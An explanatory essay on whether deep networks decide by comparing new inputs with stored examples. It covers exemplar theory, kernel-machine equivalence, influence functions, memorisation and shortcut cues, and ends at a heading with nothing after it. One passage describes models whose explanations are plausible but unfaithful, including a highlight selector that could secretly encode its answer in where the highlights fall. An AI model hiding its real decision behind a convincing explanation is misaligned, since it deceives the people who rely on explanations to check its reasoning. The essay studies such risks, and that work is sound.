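# How deep networks reach answers by strategies unlike human reasoning from cases, and whether their explanations can be trusted

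## What is case-based reasoning, and when does an explanation match a computation?

A deep neural network is a computer system that learns a task, such as telling a tumour from a cyst, from examples instead of following steps that a person wrote. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are mostly right. The trained network has a procedure for getting from input to output, called its decision rule or strategy. That procedure exists only as arithmetic, and the people who built the network may be unable to state it.

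Whether a deep network reasons from cases is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one network to the next. Doctors remember similar patients and lawyers look for precedents, so users tend to assume that a network trained on thousands of past cases does much the same with a bigger memory. If it does not, an explanation such as "this patient resembles those patients" can be convincing but wrong. Judging such explanations takes some background on how people and programs reason from cases, and on what it means for an explanation to match the computation behind an answer.

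### Reasoning from cases

Case-based reasoning means deciding a new case by retrieving similar past cases and reusing or adapting their outcomes. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) give the example of a physician whose patient reminds them of one they saw two weeks earlier. If important symptoms prompted the memory, rather than something like hair colour, the physician can use the earlier diagnosis and treatment for the current patient.

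Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into a cycle of four steps. The reasoner retrieves the most similar past case or cases, then reuses what they contain to propose a solution. It revises the proposal by testing it in the real world or having a teacher evaluate it, and repairing it if it fails. Finally, it retains whatever seems useful for future problems.

General knowledge usually supports the cycle. A physician's knowledge of anatomy and of which conditions cause which helps determine which symptoms should count when comparing two patients. It also helps the physician adapt an old treatment when the new patient differs in some important way. Aamodt and Plaza regard the ability to modify an old solution as characteristic of typical case-based methods. They consider simply giving a new item the class of the most similar old one a related but more limited method.

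The best-known method of that limited sort is k-nearest neighbours. The program stores every training example as a list of numbers, measures the distance from a new item to each of them, and picks the k closest, where k might be 5 or 15. Its answer is the majority label among those neighbours, or the average of their values if the task is to predict a quantity. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, note that case-based systems typically use this method for retrieval, and that success can depend heavily on how much weight each feature gets in the distance. The method has a rare advantage for explanation, because anyone can inspect the neighbours that produced an answer.

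### Prototypes, exemplars and rules

Psychologists came to similar ideas by studying how people sort things into categories. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested the traditional view that a category is defined by a set of features all its members share. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list the attributes of things like chairs, telephones, oranges and olives. Across six categories of 20 members each, they found a single attribute true of all 20 members in four categories and none in the other two. The shared attributes didn't work well as definitions either, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread. Instead, each member shared some attributes with some of the others, and the members people rated as most typical were those that overlapped most with the rest.

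This work contributed to prototype theory, which holds that people classify a new item by comparing it with a prototype, a stored representative of the category. Rosch and Mervis said they were describing how categories are built, not how the mind processes them, which left room for a rival theory.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed a rival exemplar theory, in which people need no summary of a category because they can judge entirely from particular remembered examples, or exemplars. Their model gives two items a similarity score between 0 and 1 on each dimension, then multiplies the scores. A mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but its near-zero score for being alive brings the product close to zero, so people don't classify it as a person.

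Because the model multiplies similarities across features, one very close exemplar can also outweigh two moderately close ones. Suppose each mismatched feature halves the similarity. An item that differs from one exemplar in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An item that differs from both in two features has the same number of mismatches but a total similarity of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Across four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, this model fitted people's choices better than models that add up the evidence from each feature separately, including prototype theory.

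Robert Nosofsky generalised the model to items that vary continuously. Each item becomes a point in a psychological space, and its similarity to an exemplar at distance d is e^(−c·d), so that similarity falls off quickly at first and then more slowly. The constant c sets how steep the fall is. For two categories, A and B, the probability that a person puts a new item in A is:

P(A) = [sum of e^(−c·d) over A's exemplars] ÷ [sum of e^(−c·d) over all exemplars of A and B]

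If c = 1, A's exemplars are at distances 1 and 2 from the new item, and B's are at distances 2 and 3, then A's total is 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503 and B's is 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.185. The probability of A is therefore 0.503 ÷ 0.688, or about 0.73. With c = 2, nearby exemplars get more of the weight, and the probability of A rises to about 0.88.

In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky applied the formula to an earlier experiment in which volunteers learned to assign descriptions of people to two clubs. Afterwards, they were surest about the club membership of the two prototypes, which they had never seen, but surest of having seen certain descriptions that had come up often in training. Other researchers had concluded that people must store something abstract as well as the exemplars. Nosofsky's model used only exemplars and one adjustable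 number, yet it reproduced the order of both sets of ratings almost perfectly (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.94). The volunteers may still have stored prototypes, but the result shows how hard it can be to infer a strategy from a set of answers.

People also use explicit rules, so human reasoning is only partly case-based. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025), participants learned to predict one number from another. The true relationship was V-shaped, but training covered only the region near the bottom of the V, where all the outputs were low. Everyone did well on new inputs within that region. On inputs outside it, some participants continued the arms of the V upwards, as someone who had grasped the rule would. The others kept predicting values like those they had already seen.

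*Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations* reports that about half of the participants in one task generalised by the rule and half by the features of the items. Considerable variation remained among people who had learned the training items well. Herzog and Goldwater found that people leaned consistently towards rules or exemplars across five tasks, and that this leaning was unrelated to working memory. But they also cite evidence that people switch when a strategy goes badly, and that judgments in real medical settings draw on both strategies at once. Applying a rule would therefore not by itself make a network's reasoning unlike a person's.

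### How two strategies can agree and then part

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) gives a small example of the problem. A learner sees three objects with made-up names. A green diamond is called a "dax", while a purple circle and a purple diamond are each called a "fep". The learner must then name a green circle.

One system might use the rule that green things are daxes. Another might apply Nosofsky's formula with c = 1, counting each mismatch in colour or shape as a distance of 1, and choose the more likely name.

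| Object | Name given in training | Answer by rule | Exemplar formula: probability of "dax" | Answer by exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | dax | dax | 0.67 | dax |
| Purple circle | fep | fep | 0.09 | fep |
| Purple diamond | fep | fep | 0.21 | fep |
| Green circle | (new) | dax | 0.42 | fep |

Both systems get all three training objects right, so further checks on those objects would not tell them apart. They give different answers for the green circle. It matches one dax in colour and one fep in shape, which would be a tie, but the distant purple diamond tips the formula slightly towards "fep", whereas people typically say "dax". Dasgupta and colleagues give the purple diamond no weight here because it shares neither feature with the green circle, so they treat their exemplar learner as undecided.

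The example also suggests a test, which is to train a system on the two diamonds alone, train a fresh copy with the purple circle added, and compare their accuracy on green circles. Adding the purple circle should make no difference to a rule-based learner but should make an exemplar-based one less accurate. In the simplest version of this test, with points on a plane, Dasgupta and colleagues found that neural networks fell between a purely rule-based model and a purely exemplar-based one. But this finding is about how networks generalise, and a system can behave as if it were comparing exemplars without storing any.

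### Inside a deep network

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. With inputs of 3 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 1, the total is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. A common choice of function keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit would send 0.5 to the next layer.

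Training sets the weights by running a great many examples through the network, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and nudging every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, an ordinary network can run without its training data. Unlike k-nearest neighbours, it keeps no list of cases to consult, although its weights may still contain a good deal of information about particular examples.

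The activations for an input are the numbers that the network's units compute for it. A layer with 500 units produces 500 activations for each input, which can be used as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, called a latent space. Distances in this space show which inputs the network treats as similar at that layer, which may differ from the inputs people consider similar.

Even without a network, which cases are most similar depends on the features used to compare them. In *Position*, Dodge (2022) draws a point on a two-dimensional plot whose nearest neighbours are A, then B, then C. Removing one of the two features changes the order to B, A, C, and removing the other instead changes it to C, A, B. A network builds its own features, so the most similar cases by its measure may be quite different from the ones a person would choose.

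Activations show what a network computed, but not which parts of the computation mattered for the answer. To find those parts, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change an input or an activation and see whether the output changes. One early method, which Keane and Kenny trace to a Korean group working around 1999, sets a single input feature to zero and records how much the prediction changes. Averaging this change over the training set gives a rough measure of how much the network relies on the feature. However, zero may be an unrealistic value for some features, such as the number of rooms in a house, and the network can respond oddly to unrealistic inputs.

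### Three kinds of explanation

Explanations of a network's output mostly take one of three forms: similar examples, feature attribution and written reasoning.

Keane and Kenny illustrate explanation by similar examples with a network that predicts house prices. A second program uses k-nearest neighbours to find similar houses in the same data, weighting each feature by how much it seems to matter to the network. The user sees the predicted price beside a few comparable houses that sold for about as much. This explanation is post-hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces it after the network has been trained. The network did not directly use the comparable houses to compute the price, and Keane and Kenny say the scheme's success depends partly on how closely the extracted feature weights match what the network does.

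Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, often shown as a heat map over an image or text. Language models may also produce written reasoning, either as a chain of thought before they answer or as a self-explanation when someone asks why they gave that answer.

All three can fall short in two ways, which Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, describe with two terms from logic. An explanation is sound to the extent that its contents are true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. The study used explanations of a music recommender that chose artists by finding the 15 listeners most like the user, then chose songs with 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about a song. Showing the user only five of the 15 listeners made the explanation less complete,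 but the recommender did use those five. Explaining the choice of songs with a single question about one feature, instead of the 100 trees, made the explanation less sound, because the recommender did not choose songs that way.

Dodge therefore argues that similar examples are a sound explanation for k-nearest neighbours and for little else. Users can sometimes see the mismatch themselves. In earlier work on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, Dodge and colleagues generated explanations that cited people with the same recorded features as the defendant. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the outcome that the model predicted, so the examples were evidence against the prediction they were meant to support.

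### Plausible and faithful

When an explanation doesn't match the computation, often nothing looks wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. An explanation can have either without the other. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce similar text, but nothing in that training ties the text to the computation of the model being explained. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, accompanied by a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

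Testing whether an explanation helps users does not measure whether it is faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who knew enough about the model to judge would not need the explanation.

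The last step is to test the explanation against the model. A heat map implies that certain words mattered, so a researcher can erase the top-scoring words and see whether the output changes, or keep only those words and see whether it stays the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check is useful only if the explanation could fail it. Some methods produce the same explanation even after a researcher replaces the model's weights with random numbers, so they are not describing what the model learned.

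Few explanations would pass every such test on every input. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and range of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of post-hoc explanations, but they think an explanation built into the network, so that the answer has to pass through it, needs testing too. Their second paper of that year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, shows what can go wrong. It looks at systems in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor receives only those words. The highlight is faithful in the sense that the predictor has no other input. But the selector could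 determine the answer itself and encode it in the highlight, for instance by marking the start of the text for "positive" and the end for "negative". A reader would wrongly assume that the answer was based on the meaning of the highlighted words.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested this possibility by training another classifier to guess such systems' decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. They take this as evidence that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using the positions, not as proof that the predictors did so.

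## Does a trained network decide by comparing new inputs with stored examples?

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) makes a serious mathematical argument that a trained network in effect compares each new input with all its training examples at once. An ordinary network keeps no list of these examples, but on this account they are blended into its weights.

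### Networks as kernel machines

A kernel machine is an older kind of learning program that keeps some of its training examples and compares every new input with them. Leaving aside an optional last step, its output for a new input x is:

y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + ... + b

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are training examples, K measures how similar two inputs are, each coefficient a sets how much an example counts, and b is a constant. Nosofsky's model of human classification also adds up similarities to remembered examples, so if networks have this form, they would seem to be the same kind of model.

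Domingos proved that a network has approximately this form if it learned by gradient descent, the standard way of nudging weights in training. The measure of similarity is an unusual one. For any input, the gradient is a list of numbers showing how much the output would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. Two inputs count as similar if the same small changes to the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. To measure this, one multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The path kernel totals this similarity over the whole course of training:

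K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, which starts at 0. In its two training examples, an input of 2 should give 4, and an input of −1 should give −3. Both outputs start at 0, so they need to change by 4 and −3. One training step of size 0.1 changes w by 0.1 × (4 × 2 + (−3) × (−1)) = 1.1. Given a new input of 3, the trained model outputs 1.1 × 3 = 3.3.

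Comparing the new input with the training examples gives the same answer. In this model the gradient at an input is the input itself, so the new input's similarities to the two examples are 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 × (−1) = −3. Multiplying each similarity by the step size and that example's error, then adding the results, gives 0.1 × 4 × 6 + 0.1 × (−3) × (−3) = 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.3.

Domingos takes this to mean that a deep network's weights are "a superposition of the training examples". His view would also help explain why networks can fail abruptly on inputs unlike their training data, as kernel machines tend to do.

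### Coefficients that change with the input

In an ordinary kernel machine, training fixes each example's coefficient before any new input arrives. In Domingos's version, the coefficient depends on the new input, because it is an average of the example's error signal over training, with more weight on the moments when the example and the new input were most similar.

Suppose the error on a training example is 4 at an early step and 1 at a later one. If a new input's similarity to the example is 3 at the early step and 1 at the later one, the coefficient is (4 × 3 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 3.25. If another input's similarity is 1 and then 3, the coefficient is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Both inputs have the same total similarity to the example, but the example has almost twice as much weight for the first input. Domingos acknowledged that typical kernel machines differ in this respect, because their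 coefficients don't depend on the new input.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found these coefficients difficult to interpret. They preferred to stop the derivation one step earlier and leave the result as a running total of error times similarity at each moment of training. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the original proof's need for infinitely small training steps. Their result is exact for networks of ordinary size trained in ordinary steps. In general it gives a separate kernel machine for every training step. With the standard loss for classification, these reduce to a single kernel machine with fixed coefficients if the untrained network gives the same output for every input.

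Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the result to the training methods most used now, such as Adam, which learn from random batches of examples. Their formula describes the network's expected output, with an error that shrinks as the training steps get smaller. It assumes that the functions inside the network are smooth, which excludes ReLU, a common function that turns negative inputs into zero. Guo, He and Morel describe the result as a kind of memory, in which training stores information that the network later retrieves through learned similarities.

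The mathematics is reasonably sound, but it doesn't show that networks retrieve cases as a person does. The one-weight model has the form of a kernel machine, yet it just multiplies its input by 1.1. Since the result covers a model that applies such a simple rule, it can't be evidence that a network uses cases instead of rules. Computing the path kernel also requires the weights from throughout training, which the finished network no longer has.

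The comparison also differs from a physician's. Every training example enters the sum, whereas the physician recalls one or two patients and adapts what worked for them. And inputs can be close in gradient space without being alike in any ordinary sense. In Domingos's example, the peaks of a wave may be any distance apart as inputs but are all close in gradient space.

### Estimating the influence of one example

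A more practical approach is to ask whether the answer would have been different without a particular training example. The direct test is to remove the example and train the network again, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. It estimates how the loss, the measure of error, on a test input would change if a training example z counted for slightly more:

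influence of z on the test input = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

From right to left in the formula, ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training example z changes with the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights move in each direction. ∇L(test) converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the loss on the test input. Multiplying the result by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, estimates the effect of removing z.

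For example, a very simple model might learn the average of 1, 2 and 6, which is 3. The method predicts that removing the 6 would lower the average by a third of the distance from 3 to 6, to 2. The actual average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The error is large because the method is meant for small changes, and removing one example in three is a big change.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached the single best setting of the weights, which is rarely true of deep networks. In a small image network that had not finished training, Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects of removing examples.

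They then compared two systems that told dogs from fish, each trained on 900 images of each animal. One was a kernel machine that compared images pixel by pixel, and the other was Inception, a deep network with only its last layer retrained. Both correctly classified the same picture of a fish. The training images that mattered to the kernel machine were those with similar pixels. Among these, fish mostly helped it classify the picture correctly and dogs mostly hurt. Pixel similarity mattered much less for Inception, and some of its most helpful training images were dogs that looked very different from the fish, even by the network's own features. Those dogs presumably helped to set the boundary between the two classes, but a person asked for precedents would be unlikely to cite a dog as the reason for calling something a fish.

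### Rare examples that networks memorise

The best evidence that networks use particular cases in a recognisable way comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They measure how far a network has memorised a training example by the difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = P(correct on the example when trained with it) − P(correct on the example when trained without it)

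A typical photograph of a bee scores near 0 because the network can learn to classify it from the other bee photographs, while an odd or mislabelled photograph may score near 1. The influence of a training example on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image.

To estimate these values, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each network a random 70% of the training images so that they could compare networks trained on an image with those that were not. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of these images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. Memorising unusual images therefore helps networks classify new ones.

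They also looked for single training images that raised the network's chance of getting a particular test image right by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended this much on only one training image. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, they removed all the training images in such pairs. Accuracy fell from 72% to 45% on the affected test images, but only from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set.

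Most of these pairs look alike to people. The strongest are near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, but over 80% are weaker, and most of those show similar-looking scenes from different sources. We would expect this pattern from a system that remembers an unusual case and uses it when something similar turns up. However, the affected images make up only 2.9% of ImageNet's test set. For the rest, no single training image met the criteria, although groups of images might still matter.

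If a trained network stores examples, it does not consult a list of them at its last layer. When Feldman and Zhang kept a fully trained network's features and retrained only its last layer, they found 38 memorised examples, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. By the time a memorised image reaches the last layer, its activations are already close to those of other images in its class.

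### A gap in the addition table

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test, because we know the rule and which problems are neighbours. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on five tasks that each take two numbers: ordinary addition, addition in base 9, modular addition (where totals wrap around as on a clock), the formula a + 2b + 3, and a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. After training on a random 70% of the problems, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered all the others correctly.

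Hu and colleagues then removed a solid block from a square grid of all the sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. The block contained the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. The model still had over 95% of the grid for training, more than before, and every number in the block still appeared in other sums. The training data could include 50 + 12 and 7 + 50, but not 50 + 50. After training, the model answered correctly near the edges of the block but failed in the middle, which the researchers call a hole, although someone who had learned to add in columns would have had no trouble with those sums.

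The holes appeared wherever the researchers placed the block, and also when the numbers ran up to 499. They persisted when the researchers repeated some training problems to make every number equally common. The hole vanished when the block was only 10 numbers wide, as expected if the model needs nearby training examples.

Training the model to write out its working changed which sums it got wrong. It could now do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, because the second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step had been in the block removed from training. The model could combine steps it had seen, but it couldn't work out one it hadn't.

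Hu and colleagues conclude that these models do case-based reasoning, but they use the term for a pattern of behaviour and say they do not mean retrieving cases from a database. Their results with larger models on base-9 addition are less uniform than the conclusion suggests.

| Model | Training | Result inside the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | From scratch | 30% correct, against 92% with a random split |
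| Llama-2-7B | Pretrained on text, then fine-tuned | No clear hole |
| Llama-2-7B | As above, with the letters A to I for digits | Hole |
| GPT-3.5 | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 97.5% correct, against 99.98% with a random split |

The hole returned with letters, which suggests that pretraining had taught Llama something about digits rather than a general ability to extract rules. But GPT-3.5 got nearly everything right even though its gap was 300 numbers wide. Hu and colleagues attribute its few errors to case-based reasoning and suggest that stronger models can draw on more distant cases. This suggestion makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because one can credit any success to cases further away.

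A deeper problem with tests that remove training data is that they also change what the model learns. Hu and colleagues found holes even in a type of small network for which other researchers had identified a general algorithm for modular addition. The holes could mean that the network compares cases after all, or that it needs a full set of examples to learn the algorithm but not to run it.

One of their smaller experiments avoids this problem by leaving the model unchanged. They gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples of base-9 addition in its prompt, five that differed from the question by one digit and five chosen at random. They then hid different combinations of examples and measured the loss of accuracy. The similar examples mattered more than the random ones in all 14 problems, which they had chosen because worked examples helped a great deal. Because the examples are in the prompt when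 the model answers, it could literally be comparing the question with them.

Teaching the rule explicitly also made a large difference. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on 100 sums of up to five digits, in which it had to recite each rule as it applied it. It then got over 95% of 12-digit sums right.

### Facts and procedures in language models

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two models from the company Cohere, which had 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They then used influence functions to rank 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data by how much each had contributed to a given response, including its written working.

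The 500 documents that mattered most contained the answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger one's. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, a search of part of the collection found documents containing some of the steps, but these documents were not among the top 500.

The influential documents for mathematics were more often about method. For questions asking for the slope of a line through two points, documents giving the procedure in code or formulas were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent among questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the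 models combine procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers.

This is good evidence that the network doesn't look up stored answers, but weaker evidence against reasoning from cases in general. Many of the influential documents worked through similar problems with different numbers, and Aamodt and Plaza describe a typical case-based reasoner as adapting old solutions to new problems. But the same documents helped across a whole type of problem, whatever the numbers, which looks more like a learned method than a search for the closest case.

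The ranking method has problems of its own. Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the pretraining data, so rare but important documents may have been missing. They consider this unlikely to explain the results, given how relevant the top documents were. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so a fact can only come from the documents that state it, and reports that attribution gets worse when several documents repeat the same information. A product as common as 3 × 7 = 21 must occur in a vast number of documents, so it is possible that no single document ranks highly even if the model has simply memorised the product.

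Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, object that earlier studies, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, never checked whether high-scoring documents had the property that mattered. A document might score well because of some other feature that tends to accompany that property. They trained one model on data that included sentences with a given property, such as a certain grammatical construction or a fact about a capital city, and another with all those sentences removed, to confirm that the related ability came from them. Then they tested whether influence functions picked those sentences out. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property itself, and the results varied with the task, the method and the size of the model. A single highly ranked document is therefore not a reliable explanation of a single answer.

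### Depending on examples and comparing with them

A network's answers can depend on its training examples even if it never compares new inputs with them. Such dependence is easy to show, because it means only that training without certain examples would change the answer. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each feature, to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed all but four of the young children from the data, and three of those four had returned. The model then misjudged many other children. For one such child, the four in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model kept no record of those four children and used only the weights that their data had helped to set.

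If a network compares new inputs with stored examples when it runs, some part of it would have to respond to how close an input is to something retained from particular training examples, and altering what it retained should change its answers for similar inputs. Retraining experiments and influence scores can't establish this, because they concern how training shaped the network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) changes the training data to test which examples help form particular working parts of a language model, but those parts may run without referring to the examples. Prototype networks make the comparison an explicit step, so researchers can at least examine it directly.

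To show that a network compares examples as people would, we also need evidence about the kind of similarity it uses. Koh and Liang's kernel machine compared each picture with stored ones, but it compared their pixels, and people don't recognise a fish that way. Feldman and Zhang's pairs support the claim better because they look alike to people. But two photographs of the same unusual bobsled share a shape, a colour and a background, and the network may be using only one of these.

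## Which cues do image networks use that people do not?

Training can reward a network for recognising a bobsled by its background, because the network can use any cue that reduces its error, whether or not a person would think it relevant. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual data but relies on something other than what the task's designers meant to test.

Shortcuts are easy to miss because they can improve test results. Suppose a collection contains 100 pictures of horses and 100 of other things, and a network using shape alone classifies 80 of each correctly. A photographer's tag appears on one in five of the horse pictures and on nothing else. If the network also calls anything with a tag a horse, it should recognize about four of the 20 horses it would otherwise miss, raising its accuracy from 80% to about 82%. Test pictures from the same collection have the same tags,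 so the test will show the improvement too. The problem will show only when someone tests the network on pictures from elsewhere or adds the tag to a picture of something else, such as a car.

Researchers often call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

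### Tags on horses and borders around aeroplanes

One of the best-known shortcuts in image recognition is using a source tag to recognize pictures of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers that both did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used heat maps, which have reliability problems, to see which parts of a horse picture influenced each classifier's answer. One classifier's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

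The researchers then checked the heat map by editing the pictures. Cutting off the tag greatly weakened the second classifier's "horse" output, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The classifier that relied on the tag was an older kind of system, though, not a deep network. It used Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small patches of an image. The deep network's map highlighted the horse, and the network's output hardly changed without the tag.

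But the deep network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the researchers' software padded the edges, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output for aeroplanes. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through the heat maps by hand, and found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups.

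Shortcuts also turn up in medical products. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' skin markings with melanoma. The classifier's false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test.

### Texture, shape and invisible patterns

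Also in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, an influential comparison of people and image networks. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard design for image recognition, and they look for the same small patterns all over an image. The researchers made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People tended to name the shape, while CNNs tended to name the texture.

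Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that the "textures" included colours and pieces of outline and filled the background as well as the object, which gave the network more texture than shape to work with. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The basic idea of the test is also flawed, because a network might follow texture when it conflicts with shape, yet do perfectly well without texture on ordinary pictures.

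Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 pictures in 16 categories, and their 20 human participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

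| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed away | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (a CNN), basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images paired with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The CNN with basic training did fairly well on images without texture but very badly on images cut into small, shuffled pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape, such as the outline of a part, much more than people do. Better training of the same design removed much of the difference, and CLIP came within about three percentage points of people on every test. Being large and new was not enough to close the gap, since some other modern CNNs kept less than a quarter of their accuracy on the 6 × 6 test.

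This is good evidence against a fixed preference for texture, but the test has weaknesses. The researchers chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, so a network may do better partly because it saw something like the test during training. CLIP lost the same amount of accuracy as people, but this does not prove that it uses the same cues.

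The cues a network uses also depend on its training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design on satellite images, it relied much more on texture, and on several sets of medical images it relied more on colour. Fields and residential areas differ mainly in texture, so texture may be the right cue for satellite images.

Another experiment from 2019 suggests that some useful cues are invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network would put each one in a different class. They then labelled each photograph with that class. A photograph of a dog might look unchanged but be labelled "cat", so the whole collection would seem mislabelled to a person. Yet a new network trained on this collection classified unaltered photographs much better than chance.

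The new network could not have learned this from the visible animals, because their labels were wrong. It must have learned from the invisible patterns, which must also occur in ordinary photographs of the class. So a cue that people can't see may be a real regularity in the data, unlike the tag on the horse pictures, which was an accident of that collection.

Different cues also lead to different judgments of similarity. Researchers can compare people's judgments with a network's by showing people three pictures, asking which is the odd one out, and checking whether the network's latent space places the other two closest together. In earlier work cited by Burgert and colleagues, Lukas Muttenthaler and others argue that a network's agreement with people's concepts depends more on what it learns from than on its size. Muttenthaler's group later collected a new set of human judgments for *Aligning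 Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which aims to bring networks closer to people for both broad categories and fine distinctions.

### Radiologists and blurred mammograms

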